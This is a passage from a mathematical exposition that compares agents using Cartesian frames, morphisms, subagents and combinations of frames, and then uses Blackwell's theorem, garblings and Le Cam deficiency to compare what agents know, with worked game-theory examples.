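|---|---|---|
| offer | y | x |
| refuse | x | x |

There are morphisms in both directions between this agent and one whose table has the single entry x. The agent that can shake hands copies the other by refusing. The agent with no choice copies the first by treating its only state as "other side refuses", where both options give x. The driver who had only a highway copied the driver with two roads in the same way.

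The two agents therefore have the same ensurable sets, controllable sets and guaranteed payoffs, even if they randomise. Yet only one of them can take part in a handshake. Suppose a handshake is worth 1, no handshake is worth 0, and the other side offers its hand nine times out of ten. The agent that can shake hands has an expected payoff of 0.9 if it offers its hand, while the other agent gets 0.

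The equation for randomised choice explains how this is possible. Suppose D's agent assigns a probability to each of its states. If it plays g(a), it expects what C's agent would expect from a if the probability of each state f were moved to h(f). In the handshake example, h moves all the probability to "other side refuses". D's agent therefore does as well as C's agent would if nobody offered a hand, but C's agent may be in a world where the other side sometimes does. Copying a strategy preserves the results it guarantees, but not the chance of results that depend on a helpful environment.

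### Exactly which claims carry over

In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, presented at Stanford in 1998, the logician Johan van Benthem worked out which claims morphisms preserve. He was more interested in mathematical structures than in agents. For example, a continuous function between two spaces is a morphism if we treat points as options and open sets as states. His theorem applies to tables whose entries are yes or no, but the idea extends to finite frames with any outcomes.

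A basic claim has the form "option a gives outcome w in state e". A *flow formula* is any claim we can build from basic claims and their denials using only "and", "or", "some option" and "every state", as often as we like and in any order. We may not use "every option" or "some state".

If there is a morphism from C to D, every flow formula that is true of C is also true of D. Where the formula requires C's agent to have some option a, the function g gives D's agent the corresponding option g(a). Where it requires something to hold in every state of C, that holds in particular in the state h(f) for every state f of D. The formula's basic claims have the same truth value in C and D because a·h(f) and g(a)⋆f are the same outcome.

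For finite frames, the converse also holds: if every flow formula without free variables that is true of C is true of D, then there is a morphism from C to D. Van Benthem proves this by building g and h one value at a time. A shorter proof uses a single formula. Let a₁, …, aₙ be C's options, and consider the claim:

"There are options b₁, …, bₙ whose outcomes, in every state, match the entries of one of C's columns."

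This is a flow formula because "one of C's columns" means a finite list of possibilities joined by "or". It is true of C, since we can take C's own options. If it is true of D, we get a morphism by letting g send each aᵢ to bᵢ and h send each state f to a matching column.

The formula for matching pennies is true of an agent if it has a pair of options such that, in every state, exactly one of the two gives y. It is false of the agent that always gets x and of the agent with one safe option and three gambles, which is why the second agent could not copy the player despite having better payoffs.

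The table below applies the rule to some claims one might make about an agent.

| claim | form | always carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| the agent can ensure S | some option, every state | yes |
| in each state, some option would give S | every state, some option | yes |
| two of its options never give the same outcome | some two options, every state | yes |
| S could happen | some option, some state | no |
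| S happens whatever anyone does | every option, every state | no |
| S is observable | every two options, some option, every state | no |

The second claim is weaker than ensuring S, because the option needed may differ between states and the agent may not know which state it is in. It is still a flow formula, and it distinguishes matching pennies from the table with the single entry x, since every state of matching pennies has an option that gives y. The fourth claim fails in the handshake example, where y could happen for one agent but not for the other. The fifth can fail if an agent gains an option that leads to a new outcome.

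For infinite tables, van Benthem proves a different form of the theorem, in which a first-order claim carries over along every morphism exactly when it is logically equivalent to a flow formula. First-order claims quantify over individual options and states but not over sets of them.

The logician Solomon Feferman heard van Benthem's presentation and found a stronger result by a different method. In *Ah, Chu!*, he considers only morphisms that leave every option and state unchanged, so D differs from C only by having extra options and lacking some states. Any first-order claim that stays true under all of these changes must be equivalent to a flow formula. This fits the earlier observation that an agent can become stronger only by gaining options or facing fewer states.

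Feferman also allows claims about whether two options are identical. One such claim, "There are at least two options", stays true when options are added, but it can become false if a morphism translates two duplicate options into one. Parente (2024), in *Properties Preserved by Classes of Chu Transforms*, therefore excludes from the flow formulas any claim that two options are different. This exclusion doesn't matter here, since we have been ignoring duplicates.

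### Why observability can disappear

An agent that can copy another's strategies can't always observe everything the other can, which is the most surprising failure in the table. Garrabrant calls observables "much less well-behaved than controllables" and shows only that equivalent frames have the same observables. In the earlier example, the rain became unobservable when an agent that had to carry an umbrella gained the option to leave it at home.

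Even so, D's agent keeps every conditional plan that C's agent has. Suppose that S is observable in C, and let a be C's option for "if S, then a₀, otherwise a₁". In any state f where g(a) gives an outcome in S, that outcome is a·h(f), which equals a₀·h(f) and therefore g(a₀)⋆f. When the outcome is outside S, the same reasoning shows that it equals g(a₁)⋆f. So g(a) is D's version of the plan "if S, then g(a₀), otherwise g(a₁)". S can be unobservable in D only because D's agent has other options that it cannot combine in this way.

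The problem therefore disappears if every option of D is the translation of some option of C. Van Benthem had suggested that claims about "every option" would then carry over too, and Parente proves that the first-order claims that carry over are exactly those that can be built once claims about "every option" are also allowed. Observability is a claim of this kind, so a promise that rules out some states never makes a property unobservable, as long as the agent gains no new options along with it.

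Parente's main theorem concerns a weaker condition called density. Translated to frames, density allows D's agent to have new options, as long as in each state they produce only outcomes the copied options could already produce there. Claims of the form "no option gives this outcome in this state" then also carry over.

For example, an agent that sees the weather before deciding whether to take its umbrella has two more options than an agent that chooses blind, but neither option gives it a new outcome in rain or in sun. "The weather is not up to the agent" is true of both agents. It would be false of the agent that sees the weather if one of its new options could stop the rain.

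### When extra options hurt

If D's agent differs from C's only in having more options, it is at least as strong. Yet people sometimes do better by giving up an option, a move that Garrabrant's series calls committing. In the game of Chicken, Ann and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. These are Ann's payoffs:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| swerve | 3 | 1 |
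| go straight | 4 | 0 |

Bob's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. If both can steer, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, since swerving and going straight both give an average of 2.

Now suppose that Ann locks her steering wheel where Bob can see it, so that she can only go straight. Bob gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves, and Ann gets 4. Locking the wheel has doubled her payoff, even though her former self could copy the only strategy she has left.

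This is consistent with the theorem, which is about guaranteed payoffs. Ann can guarantee 1 by swerving if her wheel works, but only 0 if it is locked, because Bob might go straight anyway. Losing the option to swerve therefore lowers her guaranteed payoff.

A morphism compares the two agents while holding the environment's state fixed. If Bob is going to swerve, Ann gets 4 by going straight whether or not she has locked the wheel. So in each state, Ann can get the same result with a free wheel as with a locked one. But copying the locked car's path doesn't make Bob swerve, because he swerves only when he sees that she can't steer. More information can hurt an agent in the same way if others know the agent has it.

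We can include Bob's reaction in the table by making each state a complete plan for what he does when he sees a free or a locked wheel.

| | always swerves | swerves only if the wheel is free | swerves only if the wheel is locked | never swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave the wheel free and swerve | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| leave the wheel free and go straight | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| lock the wheel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

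Locking the wheel is now one of Ann's options, and it is her best one if Bob swerves only for a locked wheel. An Ann with all three options can copy both an Ann who has no lock and an Ann whose wheel came locked from the factory.

The difficulty returns if Bob reacts to something that the table leaves out, such as whether Ann's car has a lock. We could add this to his plans too, but any comparison of two agents assumes that the environment does not respond to which agent is in it. If it does respond, an agent that is at least as strong as another may still end up worse off.

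Extra options cannot hurt in this way in a finite zero-sum game, where the opponent gains exactly what the agent loses. If both sides play as well as they can, the agent's average payoff is the most it can guarantee by randomising, and we have seen that an agent that can copy another can guarantee at least as much. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* says the copying agent is strictly better off in a zero-sum game, but this is too strong because the extra options may be useless.

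## When every outcome can be reproduced: subagents and combined agents

A morphism preserves guarantees, but it can leave out outcomes that the copied agent could reach. The driver who has only a highway can copy the driver with two roads, but she can never get the value of 7 that the seaside road gives in sun. A stricter relation prevents this by requiring that every state of the copied agent's environment be included.

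### Covering every state

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). C's agent is a *subagent* of D's agent if, for every state e in E, there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a state f in F such that

h(f) = e.

*Cartesian frames definitions* calls this the covering definition, because the morphisms from C to D together cover all of C's states. Different states may need different morphisms.

Every outcome in C's table then appears in D's. Take any outcome a·e, and choose a morphism and a state f with h(f) = e. Then

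g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) = a·e,

so the outcome is in row g(a) and column f of D's table. The same f works for every option of C, so D's agent can reproduce the whole column e.

The highway-only driver fails this test as a copier because her table contains neither 1 nor 7. The driver with three roads passes because the morphism that leaves the roads and the weather unchanged covers all three kinds of weather. The student who knows that her teacher is demanding can copy the ordinary student of today, but she fails the test because her table lacks the A from a typical teacher. A promise from the environment makes an agent stronger when we compare agents by morphisms, but it can prevent one agent from being a subagent of another.

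A morphism and a full set of outcomes are still not enough. In the handshake example, suppose a second agent can also offer a hand or refuse. Nothing happens if she refuses, but if she offers, a friendly stranger shakes her hand and a hostile one slaps her. She can copy the first agent by always refusing, and both of the first agent's outcomes appear in her table. But to reproduce the column where the other side offers a hand, she would have to translate "offer" into her own "offer", which sometimes gets her slapped. No morphism does this, because the first agent's table contains no slap.

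A subagent of a subagent is also a subagent, because we can compose the morphisms. Garrabrant and colleagues have companies in mind, where a personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department, and therefore of the company, without being a subagent of the finance department.

Shah found the general definition too unintuitive to include in his summary of the theory. He explained two special cases, commitments and teams.

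### Giving up options

An *additive subagent* faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. Ignoring duplicates, its table is the larger agent's table with some rows deleted. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, the driver with three roads commits to not taking the country road and becomes the driver with two. The subagent is called "additive" because adding the missing options restores the larger agent.

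An agent can also commit to a property of the outcome, which means keeping only the options that guarantee it. If the driver with three roads commits to a journey worth at least 5, she has to give up the seaside road because it is worth only 1 in rain. This is true even though the road would meet that minimum under cloud and exceed it in sun.

### Belonging to a team

A *multiplicative subagent* is one member of a team, with its teammates counted as part of its environment. In Shah's example, two players, Alice and Bob, can each press a big red button. The only two outcomes are that the button gets pressed or that it doesn't. Nobody else is involved, so the team faces a single state.

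| Alice and Bob together | only state |
|---|---|
| at least one presses | pressed |
| neither presses | not pressed |

Bob is part of Alice's environment, so she faces two states.

| Alice | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| press | pressed | pressed |
| don't press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice is a subagent of the team, but it takes two morphisms to cover her states, one for each thing Bob might do. The first maps the team's only state to "Bob presses" and both of her options to "at least one presses". The second maps the same state to "Bob doesn't press" and each of her options to the team option with the same result. A definition that required a single morphism to cover every state would exclude Alice.

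In general, suppose a member chooses x, its teammates choose y, and the world outside the team is in state z. The outcome is f(x, y, z) for everyone. The team's options are the pairs (x, y), and its states are the values of z. The member's options are the values of x, and its states are the pairs (y, z). The term "multiplicative" is used because the team's set of options is the product of its members' sets.

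A subagent is multiplicative exactly when the morphisms cover every state of the smaller agent and also reach every option of the larger one, so that each of the larger agent's options is the translation of something the smaller agent might do. The driver with two roads fails this test because nothing she can do translates into taking the country road.

### One definition for both kinds

Garrabrant treats commitments and teams as special cases of one relation. A second definition of this relation shows what they have in common: C's agent is a subagent of D's agent if C's agent plays a game whose result decides what D's agent does. Mathematicians call this the *currying* definition, after the practice of giving a function its inputs one at a time.

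The game is a Cartesian frame, Z, whose rows are C's options and whose entries are options of D. If C's agent plays a and Z's environment is in state x, Z returns some option b of D. If D's environment is in state f, the outcome is b⋆f. Under the definition, C must be equivalent to this two-stage game, in which the rows are C's options and the columns are the pairs (x, f).

For a football player, the columns of Z are what the rest of the team might do, and its entries are what the team as a whole does. The player's own table, C, combines the teammates' choices with everything the team faces, such as the opposing side and the referee. For someone who has made a precommitment, Z has only one column, because no one else helps decide what the earlier self does.

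To get from the covering definition to this one, let the columns of Z be all the morphisms from C to D, and let the entry for option a and morphism (g, h) be g(a). In the two-stage game, the outcome for option a, column (g, h) and state f is g(a)⋆f, which equals a·h(f). So every column of the two-stage game is a column of C. By the covering definition, every column of C occurs in this way, so the two tables differ only by duplicates. In the other direction, each column x of Z defines a morphism from the two-stage game to D, which sends a to the entry for a in column x and sends f to the pair (x, f). Together these morphisms cover every pair.

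A subagent is additive if Z can have a single column, and multiplicative if every option of D can appear somewhere in Z.

This leads to a decomposition theorem. C₀ is a subagent of C₁ exactly when there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. The idea of the proof is to build C₂ by deleting from C₁ every option that never appears in Z, the game by which C₀ decides what C₁ does. C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁ because we have only deleted rows. C₀ still plays Z to decide what C₂ does, and every option of C₂ now appears in Z, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂.

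Garrabrant gives the example of a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. Choosing football is a commitment, and the football team is an additive subagent of the undecided group. Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of the team. Other cases split less naturally into an additive and a multiplicative step, but by the theorem such a split always exists.

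Morphisms also split into two steps, a promise from the environment and then a gain in options. The second step is the same for subagents, but in the first, a subagent moves up to the larger agent by taking over its teammates' choices, without needing a promise.

### Moving a choice across the boundary

The parts of a team can be the same person making different decisions. In another of Shah's examples, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, then chooses a recipe or a restaurant accordingly. *Externalising* the first decision means treating it as made by the environment. If there are two recipes and two restaurants, Alice then has four options, each specifying a recipe in case she cooks and a restaurant in case she eats out.

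| Alice's rule | told to cook | told to eat out |
|---|---|---|
| soup or Greek restaurant | soup | Greek |
| soup or Thai restaurant | soup | Thai |
| curry or Greek restaurant | curry | Greek |
| curry or Thai restaurant | curry | Thai |

This is the part of Alice that carries out a plan made elsewhere. The planning part has the same table with rows and columns swapped. It chooses between cooking and eating out, and the rule is part of its environment. Both are multiplicative subagents of Alice, and together they make up all of her. We can also divide her additively, into an Alice who has committed to cooking and an Alice who has committed to eating out. The second has only two options, Greek and Thai, and nobody can tell her to cook.

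The two tables for Yosef's binary number game are related in the same way. The Yosef who still has to pick the third digit is a multiplicative subagent of the Yosef who has to pick both digits.

The reverse operation, *internalising*, gives the agent control of something the environment used to determine. Internalising the choice between cooking and eating out restores the original Alice. But Shah points out that the two operations do not always undo each other. The environment already determines whether it rains, so externalising that changes nothing. If we then internalise it, Alice gains control over whether it rains.

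### Cake or pie

Two agents can be subagents of each other without being equivalent. In Garrabrant's example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide.

| Alice | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | cake | cake |
| pie | pie | pie |
| let Bob decide | cake | pie |

Deleting the duplicates simplifies the table for the team of Alice and Bob. However their discussion goes, the team ends up with one or the other.

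| Alice and Bob together | only state |
|---|---|
| cake | cake |
| pie | pie |

Alice is a member of the team, so she is a multiplicative subagent of it. The team is also an additive subagent of Alice. If she commits to not letting Bob decide, her table loses its third row and its two columns become identical. Removing the duplicate column leaves the team's table, so the team is equivalent to Alice with one option given up. The original Alice is not equivalent to the team, because her table has three rows and two columns, with no duplicate rows or columns.

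Each agent can copy the other, so they have the same ensurable sets and guaranteed payoffs. Unlike the two agents in the handshake example, they also have the same possible outcomes. They differ only in Alice's third option, which lets someone else make a choice she could have made herself.

This reminds Garrabrant of mixed strategies in game theory. The third row is a mixture of the first two, and Bob acts like a random bit that the rest of the environment can't see. Garrabrant conjectures informally that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when adding and deleting options that resemble mixtures can turn one frame into the other.

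The conjecture fails for infinite frames. In one counterexample, the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the agent has two options for each state after 0. One gives x in that state, the other gives y, and both give z in every other state. If the agent gives up the option that gives x in state 1, it has a different table, with only the y option left for that state. If it then gives up the y option too, every remaining option gives z in state 1, just as in state 0. The columns for those two states are now duplicates, and deleting one and renumbering the rest restores the original table. So each agent is a committed version of the other, although neither table has an option that mixes two others.

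Garrabrant has no simple description of all the pairs of frames that are subagents of each other. Equivalent frames are, as are some degenerate cases with no environment states, and he knows of no examples that look qualitatively different from these.

### Choosing between two games

There are several ways to combine two agents into one. The *sum* of C and D is an agent that picks which of the two games to play. It has all of C's options and all of D's. Its states are pairs (e, f), because the environment must have a response for either game.

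In Garrabrant's example, Rebecca can play chess or put her plate on the board and have lunch. Suppose a bold opening beats a weak opponent and loses to a strong one, a safe opening always draws, and lunch is either soup or salad.

| sum | strong, soup | strong, salad | weak, soup | weak, salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open boldly | loss | loss | win | win |
| open safely | draw | draw | draw | draw |
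| have lunch | soup | salad | soup | salad |

The sum is the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both the chess player and the diner. It can copy the chess player by playing chess and ignoring what is for lunch, and it can copy the diner in the same way. Any agent that can copy both, with morphisms (g₁, h₁) and (g₂, h₂), can also copy the sum. It translates the chess player's moves with g₁ and the diner's choices with g₂, and it treats its own state k as the pair (h₁(k), h₂(k)).

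The *product* describes an agent that must be ready for either game, because the environment picks which one it plays. Each of its options is a pair of plans, one for each game, and its states are all of C's states and all of D's.

| product | strong opponent | weak opponent | soup | salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bold at chess, eat at lunch | loss | win | soup | salad |
| safe at chess, eat at lunch | draw | draw | soup | salad |

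The product is the strongest agent that both the chess player and the diner can copy. The chess player knows that she will be playing chess, so she can copy the product by following the chess half of each plan. The diner can copy it by following the dining half. If both can copy some third agent, the product can too, by pairing the chess player's translation of each of that agent's options with the diner's.

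The umbrella example from the beginning is a product. In his slides, Garrabrant builds the agent that sees the weather from an agent in a world where it always rains and another in a world where it is always sunny. The agent that sees the weather is no stronger than the one in permanent rain, even though it has four options and the other has only two, because the agent in permanent rain is guaranteed that the sun will never shine.

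### Putting parts back together

The sum lets an agent use either set of options. A third operation, the *tensor*, lets it use both at once. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes the result as an agent that can do whatever the two could do as a team. Each of the tensor's options pairs one of Alice's options with one of Bob's. A state of its environment assigns a state of Bob's environment to each of Alice's options, and a state of Alice's environment to each of Bob's. For every pair of options, these assignments must make Alice's table and Bob's table give the same outcome.

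For the button, exactly two states satisfy this condition.

| tensor of Alice and Bob | nobody else presses | somebody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| at least one presses | pressed | pressed |
| neither presses | not pressed | pressed |

The second column should not appear in a game with only two players. It does because Alice's table allows for something in her environment to press the button, but doesn't specify that it is Bob. Bob's table likewise doesn't identify Alice, so the two tables leave open the possibility of a third player. Shah notes that the problem goes away if the outcomes record who pressed the button. The tensor then has a single state, and we recover the team exactly.

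The sum can also produce columns that the original table didn't have. For example, we can split a person who chooses without seeing the weather into one version that has committed to carrying an umbrella and another that has committed to leaving it at home. The sum of the two has four states, including one that wasn't in the original table, in which it rains if she carries the umbrella and is sunny if she doesn't. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (Garrabrant, 2020) therefore defines versions of both operations that can delete such states. A subagent is additive if we can complete it to the larger agent by a sub-sum, and multiplicative if we can do so by a sub-tensor.

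Garrabrant and colleagues hope to use these constructions to study whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. A combined agent has its own options, which may differ from its members', so one can apply the same standard of rationality to the group and to each member.

### Which comparison to use

The two ways of comparing agents usually agree on which is bigger. If C has at least one environment state and is a subagent of D, there is a morphism from C to D, so D's agent is at least as strong. The two comparisons disagree for the agent that has one option and no environment states, and so has no outcomes in its table.

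| agent | compared by morphisms | compared as a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| one option, no states | can copy every agent | is a subagent of every agent |
| no options, one state | every agent can copy it | is a subagent of every agent with a state |
| one option for each outcome, one state | can copy every agent with a state | every agent is a subagent of it |

The agent in the first row is the strongest by morphisms and the weakest as a subagent, in both cases because it has no states. A morphism has to give the right outcome in each of the copier's states, so an agent with no states can copy any other agent and "ensure" any property, even a contradictory one. It is a subagent of every agent because it has no states that need covering. The agent in the last row can pick any outcome, which is closer to what most people would mean by the most powerful agent.

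Morphisms suit questions about guarantees, since an agent can ensure S exactly when it can copy a bystander who is promised an outcome in S. The subagent relation can similarly test whether every possible outcome lies in S. The test uses a chooser, an agent that can pick any outcome in S and faces only one state. C's agent is a subagent of the chooser exactly when every outcome in C's table lies in S. If they all do, the chooser can reproduce any column e by picking a·e whenever C's agent would play a. If some outcome lies outside S, the chooser can't produce it.

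Suppose that a football club replaces its goalkeeper. A morphism from the old keeper's frame to the new one's shows that the new keeper can guarantee every result that the old one could, whatever the other players do. If the old keeper is a subagent of the new one, then every result that was possible before is also still possible. A result may still have become much less likely, since neither relation takes probabilities into account.

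## Copying when agents differ in what they know

Nora and Omar inspect machines for faults. Each has a detector that reads "fault" or "clear", and each then raises the alarm or keeps quiet. Nora's detector is right 90% of the time, whether the machine is faulty or sound, and Omar's is right 70% of the time. Nora is better informed, but a Cartesian frame doesn't show this, because both inspectors have the same table.

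| | faulty, reads "fault" | faulty, reads "clear" | sound, reads "fault" | sound, reads "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always raise the alarm | true alarm | true alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| follow the detector | true alarm | missed fault | false alarm | rightly quiet |
| do the opposite | missed fault | true alarm | rightly quiet | false alarm |
| never raise the alarm | missed fault | missed fault | rightly quiet | rightly quiet |

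A better detector makes the cases in the two middle columns less likely but doesn't rule them out, so we need probabilities to compare the inspectors. Statisticians and economists have a theory for making such comparisons. In it, the *true state* is the fact that the signal is about, which here is whether the machine is faulty. Each environment state in the table combines a true state with a reading.

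### Adding noise to a signal

Nora can copy Omar by making her own detector worse. If she reverses its reading at random a quarter of the time, the result is right with probability

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

She can then apply any rule that Omar might use. Whether the machine is faulty or sound, she will raise the alarm exactly as often as he would.

Omar's signal is a *garbling* of Nora's, which means that we can produce it by adding noise to hers without looking at the true state. Formally, let σ(s|θ) be the probability of reading s in true state θ. A signal σ′ is a garbling of σ if there are probabilities γ(s′|s) such that, for every θ and s′,

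σ′(s′|θ) = Σₛ γ(s′|s) σ(s|θ).

The noise γ may depend on the reading but not on the true state, because Nora sees only the reading.

Omar can't copy Nora in this way. If he reverses his reading with probability r, the result is right with probability 0.7 − 0.4r, which is never more than 0.7. Reversing one reading more often than the other doesn't get him to 90% in both true states either.

### Blackwell's theorem

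The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, began the general theory of such comparisons. Suppose that two agents can take the same acts but receive different signals about the true state, and that there are finitely many true states and readings. The following claims are then equivalent:

1. The second agent's signal is a garbling of the first agent's.
2. For any set of acts, the first agent can reproduce every pattern of behaviour open to the second. A pattern gives the probability of each act in each true state.
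3. In every decision problem, the first agent's best expected payoff is at least as high as the second's, whatever the acts, the payoffs and the prior probabilities of the true states.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, has a short proof. To show that claim 1 implies claim 2, it has the first agent garble its signal and then follow the second agent's rule, as Nora did.

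Claim 2 also implies claim 1. Suppose the acts are announcements of the second agent's possible readings, and the second agent announces what it saw. If the first agent can reproduce this pattern, its rule turns its own readings into the second agent's readings with the right probabilities, so the rule is a garbling.

Claim 3 follows from claim 2 because, for fixed payoffs and a fixed prior, the expected payoff depends only on the pattern. The remaining step is to derive claim 2 from claim 3. The first agent can randomise between rules, so its patterns form a convex set. If the second agent had a pattern outside this set, some plane would separate that pattern from the set. We can use the plane's coefficients as payoffs for each act in each true state. With these payoffs and equally likely true states, the second agent's pattern would earn more than any of the first agent's, which contradicts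 claim 3.

It is enough to check claim 3 for a single prior that gives every true state some probability. Expected payoffs depend only on the prior multiplied by the payoffs, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

A more informative signal may be no better in a particular problem. In an example from the lecture notes, one agent sees two independent readings, each 75% accurate, while another agent sees only one. The single reading is a garbling of the pair, because we can get it from the pair by ignoring the second reading. Suppose that the two states are equally likely and that an agent gets 1 for guessing the true state and 0 otherwise. When the two readings agree, the second doesn't change the best guess. When they disagree, they cancel out, and both guesses are equally good. Both agents are therefore right 75% of the time. The second reading can help in other problems, such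 as when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

A garbling also doesn't mean that the better-informed agent knows what the other agent saw. If the two detectors err independently, Omar's is right and Nora's is wrong for 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of machines. Nora can match how often Omar raises the alarm in each true state, but she can't reproduce his decision about each machine. A manager who sees both readings can therefore sometimes do better than Nora, even though Nora can match the alarm rates of any strategy Omar bases on his reading.

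### Signals that cannot be ranked

A third inspector, Priya, uses a dye test that marks half of all faulty machines and never marks a sound one. Suppose a true alarm is worth 1, a false alarm carries a penalty, and keeping quiet is worth 0. At the penalties listed below, Priya and Omar each do best by raising the alarm when their test indicates a fault. The table gives their average total for two machines, one faulty and one sound.

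| | false alarm costs 1 | false alarm costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, dye test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Omar, 70% detector | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52 |

Priya does better when false alarms are expensive, and Omar does better when they are cheaper, so neither signal can be a garbling of the other. We can also show this directly. Omar can't copy Priya because she raises no false alarms, and he can avoid them only by never raising the alarm. Priya can't copy Omar because she would have to raise the alarm for 30% of sound machines, and hence for 30% of the faulty machines that the dye doesn't mark. Including the marked machines, she would catch 65% of the faulty machines, but Omar catches 70%.

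Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two true states, the comparison between any two signals depends only on the two kinds of error, here false alarms and missed faults. One signal is at least as informative as another if, for every rate of false alarms, it lets its user catch at least as many faults. An inspector can reach a chosen rate by sometimes ignoring a "fault" reading or sometimes raising the alarm after a "clear" one.

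| share of faults caught if false alarms are | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, dye test | 50% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Omar, 70% detector | 0% | 23% | 70% | 79% |
| Nora, 90% detector | 0% | 90% | 92% | 94% |

Nora never does worse than Omar, but even she can't copy Priya. Nora's signal is sometimes wrong whichever state is true, and adding noise can't turn it into one that catches faults without any false alarms.

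Access to several incomparable signals can make up for this, even if an agent can use only one at a time. Suppose a fourth inspector has both the dye test and the 70% detector and chooses between them after learning what false alarms cost. She scores 0.50 or 0.52. An inspector who must choose between the tests by coin toss scores 0.45 or 0.51. Being able to choose is always at least as good as the coin toss, though neither test alone is. Wang (2026) proves in *Complementary Information Sources* that whenever having a choice of signals is at least as good as some fixed signal in every decision problem, the agent can copy the fixed signal using a lottery over the available ones. The agent must learn which signal the lottery drew, but the odds don't depend on the decision problem.

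### Copying approximately

Blackwell's theorem doesn't distinguish between an agent that just fails to copy another and one that comes nowhere near. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, describes how the statistician Lucien Le Cam dealt with this by introducing the *deficiency* of one signal relative to another. It measures the error that remains after the best possible garbling:

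δ(σ, σ′) = min over γ of max over θ of the distance between γσ and σ′ in state θ.

Here γσ is the signal σ with noise γ added. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two signals give to any set of readings. With only two readings, this is the difference in the probability of "fault". The deficiency is 0 exactly when σ′ is a garbling of σ.

Priya can best imitate Omar's detector by reporting "fault" for every marked machine and a third of the unmarked ones. She then reports "fault" for 66.7% of faulty machines, compared with 70% for Omar's detector, and for 33.3% of sound ones, compared with 30%. Her deficiency relative to Omar is therefore 1/30, or about 0.03. Omar can best imitate the dye test by ignoring half of his "fault" readings. He then reports "fault" for 35% of faulty machines instead of 50%, and for 15% of sound ones instead of none, so his deficiency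 relative to Priya is 0.15.

If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the deficiency is also the most that the imitator can lose, compared with the agent being copied, in any decision problem. Wang proves this. In the worst problems for our example, a correct decision is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0. If two thirds of the machines are faulty, Omar scores 0.70 and Priya 0.67, a gap of 1/30. If three in ten are faulty, Priya scores 0.85 and Omar 0.70, a gap of 0.15.

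According to *On Experiments* (2025), Le Cam originally wanted a quantitative version of *sufficiency*, which a summary has if it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown state. Cartesian frames have no such measure because they don't define distances between outcomes.

### When information hurts its holder

Blackwell's theorem applies when the true state doesn't react to what the agent knows. An opponent may react, and then extra information can harm the agent for the same reason that an extra option can.

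Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, give an example from Bassan and colleagues. A card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If their guesses differ, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither player has seen the card, player 2 guesses the opposite of player 1. Each wins $6 half the time, for an average of $3. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2 each, which is $1 less on average than if neither had seen it.

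We can also work out what happens if only one player sees the card and both know who it was.

| who has seen the card | player 1 gets | player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| neither | $3 | $3 |
| player 1 only | $2 | $2 |
| player 2 only | $1 | $4 |
| both | $2 | $2 |

The second row shows that player 1 can be worse off for having information that player 2 lacks. Player 2 knows that he has seen the card, so she repeats his guess. He could still guess at random, as he would have done without seeing the card, but she would repeat that guess too. If he could look at the card in secret, player 2 would still guess the opposite of what he guessed, and he would win $6 every time.

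### Zero-sum games

This can't happen in a zero-sum game, just as extra options can't hurt there. A player with a better signal can add noise to it and play as before, so the player's *value* (the average payoff when both sides play as well as they can) doesn't fall. For the same reason, a player's value never falls when the opponent's signal gets worse.

An *information structure* describes what both players know. It gives the joint probability of the true state, player 1's signal and player 2's signal. Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, worked out when one structure is better than another for a given player in every zero-sum game, which had been an open problem. When everything is finite, structure μ is at least as good for player 1 as structure ν exactly when there are two garblings, q and r, such that

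μ with player 1's signal garbled by q = ν with player 2's signal garbled by r.

For example, suppose that the players' signals are independent given the true state. In μ, player 1 has a 90% detector and player 2 has a 70% detector. In ν, the detectors are swapped. If we garble player 1's signal in μ, or player 2's signal in ν, we can get the same structure, in which both players have 70% detectors. So μ is better for player 1 than ν in any zero-sum game.

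One direction of the theorem follows from what we know about noise:

value of μ ≥ value of μ with player 1's signal garbled
= value of ν with player 2's signal garbled
≥ value of ν.

*Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) proves the other direction with an argument similar to the proof of Blackwell's theorem. Suppose no garbling of player 1's signal in μ matches any garbling of player 2's signal in ν. The two sets of garbled structures are convex, so a plane separates them, and its coefficients define the payoffs of a game in which each player reports a signal. If player 1 reports truthfully in ν, he gets more than he could get in μ against a truthful opponent. The game therefore has a higher value for him in ν than in μ.

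Pęski's condition resembles a morphism in that both compare two agents through a middle object, which we reach by changing the opposing side for one agent and the agent's own side for the other. For a morphism from C to D, we reach a middle table from C by choosing columns and from D by choosing rows. For Pęski's condition, we reach a middle structure from ν by weakening the opponent and from μ by weakening the player. But Pęski's theorem compares the values of games, while a morphism requires identical outcomes, and the resemblance doesn't give us a way to derive one from the other.

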